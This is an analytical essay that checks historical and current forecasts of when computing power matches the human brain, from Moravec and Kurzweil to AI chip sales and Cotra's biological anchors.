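Moravec's 1998 forecast held partly because he allowed plenty of time. He estimated that AI researchers' computers ran at about 500 MIPS that year. If such a machine cost $1,000, reaching 100 million MIPS for the same price by 2030 would require 17.6 doublings, or one every 1.8 years. His date could therefore be right even if he was wrong about computing growth accelerating.

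The result depends on the number format, however. Epoch AI's quarterly figures, weighted by spending, show that $1,000 first bought more than 10¹⁴ operations per second at 8 bits in early 2025, but still bought fewer than that at 16 bits at the end of the year. At 32 bits, Nvidia's specifications give the RTX 5080 a peak of about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations per second, so $1,000 bought roughly half of Moravec's target when the card was launched and a quarter of it at the October 2026 price. Bostrom's assumption that each signal between neurons carries about five bits supports using the 8-bit figures. But Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer, and an AI chip reaches its peak speed only on certain kinds of arithmetic.

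Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 100 times Moravec's, and his forecast also required the doubling time to keep shrinking. His formula has $1,000 buying 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2016, but AI chips took about eight years longer to reach that price, even counting 8-bit operations. Brain-equivalent hardware appears to have arrived roughly on time under his later, lower brain estimate of 10¹⁴, but that revision doesn't correct the price curve.

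Moravec's predicted date moved from 1984 to the 2020s, mostly because he changed what he was predicting. In 1974 he proposed linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers in a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. When no such project appeared, he turned to supercomputers and finally to personal computers. Cutting the machine's price from about $3 billion to $1,000 takes 21.5 doublings of computing per dollar, and raising the estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ adds another 6.6. In 1974 he found that transistor prices were falling a hundredfold every decade, or halving every 18 months. At that rate, the 28 doublings take 42 years, which moves the date from 1984 to 2026.

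Moravec's one clearly wrong forecast came from expecting prices to fall faster than usual. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he thought computing would become 100 times cheaper in five years, as pocket calculators had, and ten times cheaper in the five years after that. He estimated that $1 million already bought about a thousand small machines, each somewhat less powerful than the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. By his later account, $1 million in 1990 still bought only about a thousand MIPS, or roughly a thousand PDP-10s.

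Bostrom's forecasts concerned the world's fastest computer, whose speed can rise through higher spending as well as better chips. Between December 1997 and October 2005, the record rose from 1.5 × 10¹² to 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, doubling every 13 months. IBM had planned for its Blue Gene machine to exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second by about 2005, but the version that held the record that year reached about a quarter of that speed.

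### McCarthy's doubts about raw power

A forecast of when computer hardware will match the brain can be correct even if no intelligent machine appears by that date. In 1976 Moravec circulated an early version of his 1978 essay, which argued that AI programs performed badly mainly because computers were about a million times too slow. He compared AI with flight. Designing an efficient aircraft from first principles is very hard, but a powerful enough engine will make even a roof shingle fly, and engineers can refine the design once something flies.

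Moravec's adviser, McCarthy (1976), disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence with "even a billion times the present processing power". He believed existing computers were fast enough, but conceded that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

McCarthy's best argument was about vision. Moravec had claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the computing power to run them. McCarthy replied that, if so, a slow computer should be able to run one of these solutions slowly. By Moravec's own estimates, a PDP-10 could fully process one large image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model would need only nine hours. Nobody had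 produced such a demonstration, which suggested that researchers did not yet know the method.

The solutions were not already known, but slow computers make solutions harder to find. Moravec's program for steering a vehicle by camera took several minutes to process each image. He often needed tens of images to see whether a change had helped, so one test took hours, and ideas that required 10 or 100 times as much computation would have taken days or weeks to test. At two days per image, a program that learns from examples would take about 5,000 years to process a million images.

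### Allen's complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves also argued in 2011 that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their three ways to get that software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045, when Kurzweil expected the singularity.

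They called the obstacle the "complexity brake". The more closely scientists study a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, so each further step becomes harder. Progress in neuroscience would therefore slow while hardware sped up.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only an essay from 2001. In the book, Kurzweil had called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and argued that the resolution of brain-scanning tools was doubling every year and that databases of brain scans and models were growing equally fast. His reply to Allen added that the genome, which contains the brain's initial design, amounts to only about 50 million bytes once its repetitions are compressed. He concluded that the brain's complexity must come largely from repeating simple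 patterns and learning from experience.

The argument about scanning has a serious gap. Kurzweil showed that knowledge of the brain was growing fast in some sense, but AI Impacts points out that he never measured how many years of growth the software would require. A database can double in size without anyone understanding twice as much. The argument from genetics, similar to one Moravec made in 1998, is stronger. It sets a limit on how much design information the brain starts with, but a short design can still be very hard to find.

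### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that decades of faster computers had produced so little AI because, as funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, researchers used the falling price of computing to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. The machines that ran these programs cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 by the mid-1980s and $1,000 by 1990.

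After 1990, the computing power available to each program roughly doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read text, recognise continuous speech and drive vehicles across the country. The timing fits Moravec's explanation, though by then researchers had also spent thirty more years developing ideas.

Chess gives a better test, because computer companies kept lending chess programmers their largest machines. Chess programs improved steadily from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to world-champion level in 1997, while most other AI research stagnated. Moravec attributed this improvement to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore, along with a handful of good ideas. But chess has exact rules, so a program can use extra speed directly to search deeper. In the 1970s nobody had a comparable method for vision or language.

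Bostrom used Moravec's history to argue that AI had failed in the past for lack of computing power, and that this obstacle would soon disappear. In a 2005 postscript, he reported that the fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure for the brain, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This was evidence against the idea that sufficient hardware would quickly bring intelligence, but it was not conclusive because AI researchers did not have those machines. Moravec noted in 2004 that supercomputers above 10¹³ operations per second existed but were not available for robotics. The self-navigating vehicles that his company Seegrid was building ran on 10⁹ operations per second.

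### What large-scale learning settled

The dispute over vision shifted in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to classify photographs. Training on 1.2 million labelled images took five to six days on two graphics cards made for gamers. It would have taken more than 10,000 years on a 1-MIPS computer. In the main image-recognition contest, a version of the network left the right answer out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

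This result counts heavily against McCarthy's view that the computers of 1976 were fast enough, at least for any method that learns from so many examples. It also supports his insistence on better ideas, because in 1976 AI researchers had no established way to train networks with many layers. Krizhevsky and his colleagues used backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it. Bostrom got his hardware dates right but misjudged which software would use that hardware. In 1998 he had written that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well, whereas the 2012 network had 650,000 neurons.

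Machine learning also made much of the disagreement between Allen and Kurzweil irrelevant. Both expected neuroscience to be central to producing the software. Allen was right that neuroscience would advance slowly, since in 2025 researchers still lacked the data to simulate even the worm *C. elegans* faithfully. But developers trained useful vision and language systems without a detailed theory of the brain. Kurzweil was right that a fairly simple design could acquire complex abilities by learning, but wrong that developers would get that design by scanning brains.

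Moravec came closest to describing how developers now work. In 1998 he predicted that large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would process the training data, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into many cheaper machines. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the performance of the best AI systems within a year. A $1,000 computer can therefore run models that it could never have trained by itself, and a forecast based only on the price of home computing leaves this out.

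Better software has also made AI cheaper much faster than better chips have. Between April 2023 and March 2025, the price of generating text at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold. Over the same period, the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold did not double. Other causes, such as more efficient models and competition between their sellers, therefore account for at least a fivefold fall in price.

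## World totals for machines, human brains and living things

Some comparisons use the computing power that $1,000 buys. Others compare worldwide totals, such as all the data people have stored or the combined speed of all AI chips, with the totals for all human brains or all living cells.

### Stored data and DNA

In *Information in the Biosphere*, Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) compared the world's digital storage with the DNA in all the cells on Earth. They expected digital storage to catch up in about 110 years.

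The DNA total comes from *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015). For most groups of organisms, Landenmark and colleagues multiplied the number of cells by the average genome size. For example, there are about 5 × 10³⁰ prokaryotic cells with an average genome of 3.2 megabases (million base pairs), which makes 1.6 × 10³¹ megabases.

| Group | DNA (megabases) | Share of total |
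|---|---|---|
| Plants | 3.6 × 10³¹ | 68% |
| Prokaryotes | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 30% |
| Animals | 4.2 × 10²⁹ | 0.8% |
| Viruses | 4.0 × 10²⁹ | 0.8% |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 0.2% |
| Fungi | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 0.003% |
| Total | 5.3 × 10³¹ | |

The crossing date follows in four steps:

1. The total is 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs. Each base pair can take four forms, which is two bits of information, so a byte holds four of them. The DNA therefore amounts to 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes.
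2. Digital storage reached about 5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2014.
3. The DNA total is 2.65 × 10¹⁵ times as large, a gap of 51.2 doublings.
4. Gillings and colleagues give a growth rate of 30% to 38% a year. At 38%, storage doubles every 2.15 years and the gap closes in 110 years. At 30%, it takes 135 years.

The published figure of 110 years is thus the shortest in their range. They also write that storage has doubled about every 2.5 years, which would put the crossing 128 years after 2014, in 2142.

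Uncertainty about the amount of DNA matters less. Landenmark and colleagues give a margin of 3.6 × 10³¹ megabases either way, so the highest value is about five times the lowest, but this range moves the crossing by only five or six years. A separate estimate based on the carbon in living things gave 5.9 × 10³¹ megabases, close to the main result.

How copies are counted makes a much bigger difference. Landenmark and colleagues count every base pair as a unique piece of information, so a tree's genome counts once for each of its cells. They argue that even genetically identical organisms interact differently with their surroundings, so each adds to the biosphere's information processing. This is a good reason to count copies when measuring activity, but a weaker one when measuring storage, because a second copy of a genome contains no new information.

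For humans, Gillings and colleagues count one genome per person instead of one per cell. The genomes of 7.2 billion people come to about 10¹⁹ bytes, and digital storage in 2014 was about 500 times larger. But a 70-kilogram person has about 7 × 10¹³ cells, based on the cell mass that Landenmark and colleagues assume. If every cell's copy counts, human DNA is more than 100 billion times larger than the digital total. The crossing can therefore be in the past or many decades away, depending on which copies are counted.

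Comparing single organisms with single devices also puts the crossing in the past. The largest known animal genome would fill about 32 gigabytes, half the storage of a standard smartphone in 2015.

The growth rate is also open to question, because some of the increase in digital storage came from replacing paper and tape, which can happen only once. Less than 1% of the world's stored information was digital in the mid-1980s, compared with more than 99% by the time Gillings and colleagues wrote.

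Gillings and colleagues also compare digital storage with human memory, citing estimates that a brain can hold about 10¹² bytes. Digital storage in 2014 came to 7 × 10¹¹ bytes per person. If it doubled every 2.5 years, it would have passed the memory of all human brains within a year and a half. But storing the strengths of 10¹⁵ synapses would take about a thousand times as much memory per brain, which would delay the crossing by 25 years.

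### Messages between cells and traffic on networks

Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, compared how many bits living things and networks send each second. They counted only prokaryotes, which they estimate outnumber all other cells by about a thousand to one, and only those living in biofilms, the layers that bacteria form on surfaces. Their estimate is a product of four numbers:

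7 × 10²⁹ cells × 6 neighbours × 0.004 communicating at any moment × 10⁻⁴ bits per second = 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits per second

The estimate for networks is based on internet traffic, which was 3.8 × 10¹⁴ bits per second in 2017. Traffic was assumed to grow by 26% a year, which doubles it every three years. At that rate, the biosphere was still about nine orders of magnitude ahead in 2022. The gap in 2017 was 32 doublings, so traffic would overtake the bacteria after 96 years, in 2113.

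The last two numbers in the product are the least certain. The 0.004 comes from assuming that 40% of cells are active and that these communicate 1% of the time. If they communicated all the time, the crossing would come 20 years later. Experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* gave signalling rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² bits per second, and Lingam and colleagues chose the low end. Using the high end would delay the crossing by another 20 years. They call their approach heuristic and warn that traffic may not keep growing exponentially.

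Their two totals also measure different things. The bacterial rate is based on how much information one cell actually gets from another, but the network rate counts every bit sent, including redundant ones. Lingam and colleagues estimate that speech conveys 39 bits per second, whereas a video call can use a million bits per second to carry the same conversation. If only one in a thousand bits of internet traffic carries information in the stricter sense, the crossing comes 30 years later.

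Landenmark and colleagues estimated the activity of the biosphere from how fast cells transcribe DNA, or copy it into RNA. If cells transcribed all the world's DNA at once, at 30 bases per second, the total would be 1.6 × 10³⁹ bases per second. Real cells use only some of their genes at a time, about a quarter in growing *E. coli* and probably far fewer in the wild. This maximum is about 15 orders of magnitude higher than the total for signals between bacteria. At the 26% growth rate, it would take about 150 years to grow by that factor.

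### The energy needed to handle the data

Both crossings are about a century away, and energy could become a limit before then. In 2020 the physicist Melvin Vopson warned that if the amount of data people produce each year keeps growing exponentially, producing it will eventually take more power than the whole world uses today.

Vopson started from about 10²¹ new bits a year and assumed that each one uses the minimum energy given by Landauer's principle, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. That is three joules a year, or a ten-millionth of a watt. The world uses about 19 terawatts (trillion watts), 2 × 10²⁰ times as much. Data production would have to double 67 times to close this gap, which would take 115 years at 50% annual growth.

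By then, people would be producing 2 × 10⁴¹ bits a year, about 2,000 times as much information as all the DNA on Earth holds. Matching the DNA total by writing 10³⁸ bits in a year would take much less power. At Landauer's minimum, it would use about ten gigawatts, roughly what the world's AI chips already draw. The minimum therefore does not rule out the crossing that Gillings and colleagues predict. They add that in theory only deleting information has to use energy.

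Real equipment uses far more energy than the minimum, so practical limits would arrive sooner. Gillings and colleagues report that data centres' share of the world's electricity rose from 1% to almost 3% in a decade. If their use had then grown as fast as stored data, they would have needed all the world's electricity within 13 years. For stored data to match the DNA total, the energy efficiency of storage would have to improve almost as fast as the amount of data grows, for more than a century.

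### Kurzweil's argument for 2045

Kurzweil used world totals to date the singularity, which he expected to transform human capabilities. AI Impacts reconstructed his argument from *The Singularity Is Near*:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. This matches his figure of 10¹⁶ for one brain, multiplied by ten billion people.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
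3. The world will be spending $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers will perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains.
4. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Each year's new computers will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil put the singularity at the last step because he thought the machines of the early 2030s would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough.

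AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil gives no clear reason for waiting until machines are a billion times ahead. The date when they reach that level might work as an upper limit, since something disruptive should already have happened by then. But if computing power drives the change, adding as much of it as all human brains have, every year in the early 2030s, could be disruptive too. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about 13 years requires a doubling every five months, so lowering the threshold to a million times would bring the singularity forward by about four years.

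That growth is faster than in Kurzweil's own price formula, which does not have $1,000 buying 10²⁶ calculations per second until about 2049.

AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil confused yearly output with the total stock. He wanted to compare all machines with all brains, but he calculated only the machines built in one year. If output grows by a factor of g each year and no machines wear out, the stock at the end of a year is

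stock = that year's output × g/(g − 1)

If output grows 2.5-fold a year, the stock is 1.7 times the latest year's output. This is less than one doubling, so confusing the two barely changes the crossing date while growth is fast. AI Impacts also thinks the two are probably similar in practice. They would differ much more if output stopped growing, because the stock would keep rising as long as new machines outnumbered retired ones.

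Kurzweil also claims that machine intelligence will be better than ours because machines are more accurate and can always run at peak capacity. This step is weak too because, as AI Impacts notes, having some advantages does not make a machine better overall.

Spending has grown faster than Kurzweil expected. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reported that yearly investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion. But at the end of 2025, $1,000 bought only 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, even on 8-bit numbers. If spending stays at $1 trillion a year and performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, the computing power bought in a year will not match Kurzweil's figure for humanity until 2041, or reach a billion times that figure until about 2092.

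If chip sales instead keep growing 2.5-fold a year, those dates become 2034 and 2057. The first is close to Kurzweil's date of the early 2030s. However, performance per dollar is rising only 1.49-fold a year, so spending would have to grow 1.68-fold a year. By 2034, annual spending would be more than 60 times its 2026 level, or over half of what the world economy now produces in a year.

### AI chips against eight billion brains

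The same comparison is now possible with actual chip sales. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, where one unit has the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million. The calculation uses Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one brain:

1. An H100 can perform up to 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Fifteen million of them can perform 3 × 10²².
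2. Eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴.
3. The brains are ahead by a factor of about 270, or 8.1 doublings.
4. If machine capacity doubles every seven months, it catches up in 4.7 years, in autumn 2030.

The seven-month doubling time comes from Epoch AI's fit to the computing power of chips sold each quarter since 2022. Its 90% confidence interval is six to eight months, which puts the crossing between early 2030 and mid-2031. The fit covers sales rather than the total stock, but when sales grow steadily, the stock eventually grows at the same rate.

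Both inputs have since changed. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and that the stock had tripled during that year. In October it reported that new capacity had been doubling every nine months since 2024, which is slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023. With 20 million units and a nine-month doubling time, the crossing moves to autumn 2031. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

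Carlsmith's main range for the brain runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the choice within it matters far more than these updates.

| FLOP/s per brain | H100-equivalents needed to match humanity | Crossing from 15 million, doubling every 7 months | Crossing from 20 million, doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 40 million | Late 2026 | Late 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ | 4 billion | 2030 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 400 billion | 2034 | 2036 |

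At the lowest estimate, the crossing has probably already happened. If sales have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world total passed 40 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2026. In August, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cited Epoch AI's finding that more than 60 very large data centres had 12 million H100-equivalents, about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. This implies a world total of about 44 million, although the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

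At the middle estimate, matching the world's human brains would take 4 billion H100-equivalents, or one for every two people. If spending grows 68% a year from $1 trillion in 2026, it will reach about $13 trillion in 2031, an eighth of today's world economy. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that investment will keep growing rapidly after 2026. If spending stays flat and only the chips improve, the curves will cross in about 2036.

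Electricity would also be a problem. The first 15 million H100-equivalents draw over ten gigawatts at full load, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that cooling and other equipment roughly double a data centre's power use. Chips become twice as energy-efficient every 2.7 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. At that rate, 4 billion H100-equivalents would need about 1.2 terawatts in 2031, a third of the world's current electricity use, whereas eight billion human brains run on 0.16 terawatts.

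The extrapolation is implausible under the highest brain estimate. Reaching 400 billion H100-equivalents in 2036 would take about 34 terawatts, nearly twice the power the world now uses from all sources. Yearly spending would exceed the size of today's world economy.

The machine total also depends on how one counts. It covers all chips sold, including some not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Starting from 12 million delays each crossing in the last column by nearly seven months. Using 16-bit numbers halves the chips' speed and delays the crossings by nine months. The total uses peak speeds, which overstate what chips do in practice, but it leaves out ordinary computers and phones.

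The growth rate also depends on what is measured. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose much faster than its 8-bit computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. The larger rate may be more relevant to how much work AI can do, but it can't be used to predict when the curves will cross because nobody has measured human brains in the same unit.

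Musk's two forecasts for when AI will overtake humanity as a whole, about 2029 and then about 2031, fall in the same period. He gives no calculation in the statements reported by Marcus and Népszava. On the 20-million, nine-month trend, the first forecast would be right if a brain performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Moravec's figure. A crossing in July 2031 would require about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Both values are within Carlsmith's range, so the dates are plausible as forecasts of computing power. However, Musk postponed the expected date by two years in the two years between his forecasts.

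### Research labour

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year and human research effort grows at most 4%. At 4%, AI's growth rate is 600 times the human rate, and its doubling time is about 80 times shorter. The date when AI effort overtakes human effort also depends on how much research AI does now. If AI now supplies a thousandth as much research effort as people do, it catches up in about 2.2 years at these rates. If it supplies a millionth, it catches up in 4.3 years. If human effort did not grow at all, the ratios of growth rates and doubling times would both be infinite, but AI would close the thousandfold gap only ten days sooner.

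The growth rates are easier to interpret after the crossing. If AI and people contribute equally to research, then one year later AI effort would be 25 times as large and human effort 1.04 times, so total effort would be 13 times as large. This could greatly speed up research if the added effort is as useful as the existing effort.

The computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, so the other factor of ten in the 25-fold growth has to come from better software or from devoting more of the chips to research. Without that tenfold gain, closing the thousandfold gap would take almost eight years.

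More research effort also does not produce proportionally more discoveries. Many copies of one AI system may pursue the same ideas, and some questions require experiments that take months regardless of the number of researchers. Likewise, doubling the number of human scientists in a field rarely doubles its rate of discovery.

### What the totals leave out

The world total for machines includes many that do not work together. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power, and that the five AI developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers and systems that choose advertisements or social media posts. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI.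 That is about 3 × 10²¹ operations per second, or three million brains at the middle estimate for a human brain.

The human total has the same problem. It includes infants and people who are asleep, and even working adults use much of their brains to see, move and keep their bodies running. Eight billion people cannot concentrate on one problem. They share what they learn through speech, which Lingam and colleagues estimate carries 39 bits per second, while one AI developer can copy everything a model has learned to thousands of machines. Machines could therefore overtake people at many kinds of work long before their total computing power matches humanity's. Without suitable software, they could also pass humanity's total and still be unable to do the work.

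Other organisms have larger totals than people but have not had more influence. Plants hold 86 times as much DNA as all animals combined. Lingam and colleagues estimate that bacteria exchange about five trillion times as many bits per second as people do in conversation. Yet people have changed the planet far more quickly than bacteria have in recent centuries, because of what people do with the information they exchange.

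Gillings and colleagues interpret the growth of digital data as a possible evolutionary transition, like the origin of multicellular life or language. They suggest that digital and biological information could eventually compete, or merge into a larger system with a division of labour. But the earlier transitions they describe did not require the totals to match, since writing and printing transformed human societies when all the text in the world held a minute fraction of the information in DNA.

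## Training compute measured against a lifetime and against evolution

A computer with enough FLOP/s could run a brain-like system only if someone had already produced one. Developers produce an AI model by training it, which means running it on a very large number of examples and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, so its unit is FLOP, not FLOP/s.

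Human brains have two rough counterparts to training. Each person learns for decades, and over hundreds of millions of years evolution shaped brains that could learn. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, estimates the computation involved in both. It uses the results as "biological anchors" for the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would raise the world economy's growth rate from about 3% a year to roughly 30%.

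### A lifetime and the whole of evolution

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up:

1. Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, Carlsmith's middle estimate.
2. She allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity.
3. 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra then multiplied this by about 1,000, to 10²⁷, because AI models learn much less efficiently than children. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also start with inborn expectations about faces, language and physical objects. Cotra admitted that the factor of 1,000 was somewhat arbitrary.

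Cotra made a second adjustment on economic grounds. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if a little more computing than that could transform the economy, some company would already have paid for it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and gave less probability to values up to 10²⁷, which raised the median for the lifetime anchor to 10²⁸.

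The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons:

1. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s.
3. She assumed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, which makes 10²⁵ FLOP/s in total.
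4. 10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

On these figures, nematodes alone do slightly more computing than all human brains do today. Evolution's total is 10¹⁷ times the unadjusted lifetime figure, a gap of 56 doublings. At the 5.2-month doubling time for leading language models, crossing that gap would take 24 years.

### The anchors in between

Cotra put most of her weight on estimates between these two. She calculated them with a formula:

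training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation a model does per second of its own experience, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples it needs. H is the "effective horizon", the number of seconds of experience in each example. It measures how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether an adjustment improved it. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one that learns to run a long research project might get it only after months.

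For F she used 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for less efficient designs. For P she used 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. She took α to be about 0.8, based on how the need for data had grown in existing networks. A comment on her later *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the resulting median as 22 trillion examples. With a short horizon of 32 seconds, the product is

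10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³ = 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

which is close to the 10³¹ she reported. For a medium horizon of about nine hours she reported 3 × 10³⁴, and for a long horizon of about a year, 10³⁸. Multiplying the middle values gives lower figures for these two, 7 × 10³³ and 7 × 10³⁶. But she multiplied whole probability distributions, so her medians need not equal that product.

She was most uncertain about which horizon to choose. She thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, which suggested a long horizon. But a shorter one might be enough, because human trainers can reward a good early step without waiting for its consequences, and a model can build long chains of reasoning from short steps.

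The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but replaces the number of parameters with the 750 million bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution selected among compact genomes that code for large brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut. Cotra doubted this because, if the anchor were right, training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person would have cost less than $3 million in 2020, and nobody had done it.

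| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after both adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | | 10% |

### Three trends and a median of 2052

Each anchor is a flat line on the biological side, and the machine curve rises towards it as computing gets cheaper, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result, and developers spend more. Forecasters multiply these three trends together and call the result "effective compute". Cotra assumed that every 2.5 years, computing per dollar would double and better algorithms would halve the required computation.

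Cotra combined these trends with the weighted anchors and got a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, according to Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors*. She put the probability that it would arrive by 2031 at one in ten, and the probability that it would arrive by 2100 at nearly four in five. The chance never approaches 100% because she assumed that transformative AI will not arrive this century if training it takes more computation than evolution did.

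Her own view in 2020 was close to the model's. In 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability for AI arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was that she now thought AI would only have to automate AI research, rather than science in general, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Software work also gives quick feedback and has a lot of training data, so a short horizon seemed more plausible.

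She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, correcting this brings every crossing forward by two and a half years. She said that spending would probably grow faster once AI became profitable, and that models had kept improving with scale, as she had assumed they would.

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, however, moved the forecast later. It showed that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size, which raises α from 0.8 to 1. Cotra's model fixes the size by comparison with the brain, so more data per parameter raises the computation required. One commenter found the delay perverse, because the study had shown developers how to get better results from the same computation, which should bring AI closer. The commenter has a good point, since the forecast moved the wrong way only because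 Cotra's model assumes that a machine must be about as large as a brain.

### Capability from training compute alone

A simpler rival model from 2022 leaves out the horizons and parameter counts. It assumes that the capability of any well-designed learning system, biological or artificial, depends on its total training compute, meaning operations per second multiplied by training time. Its author ranked brains and AI systems by training compute and argued that the ranking matched their abilities.

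| System | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 10¹¹ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human language areas | 10²⁴ |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ |

The author extrapolated the growth of training compute and estimated that machines would reach the level of honey bees between 2012 and 2016, ravens between 2016 and 2024, and people between 2026 and 2032. They gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032.

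Elephants and whales are a difficulty because their brains are larger than ours. The author replied that an elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as a human's. Pilot whales have about twice as many as humans, but they mature sooner and have fewer opportunities to use tools. People also learn from earlier generations through language, so a child's training draws on far more than one lifetime of experience.

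That last reply weakens the model, because the operations in one brain no longer measure all the training behind a person's abilities. The ranking also relies on judgment, since no test compares a language model with a raven. Computation counts only if it goes into learning, but the author's list includes mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which involved no learning and used 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 5,000 times the figure for a human brain.

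### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since around 2000, rejected the whole approach. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Cotra's employer and others. It argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how quickly people learn to build minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but the second is hard to measure and the third is almost entirely unknown, and not knowing even one of them is enough to ruin the forecast.

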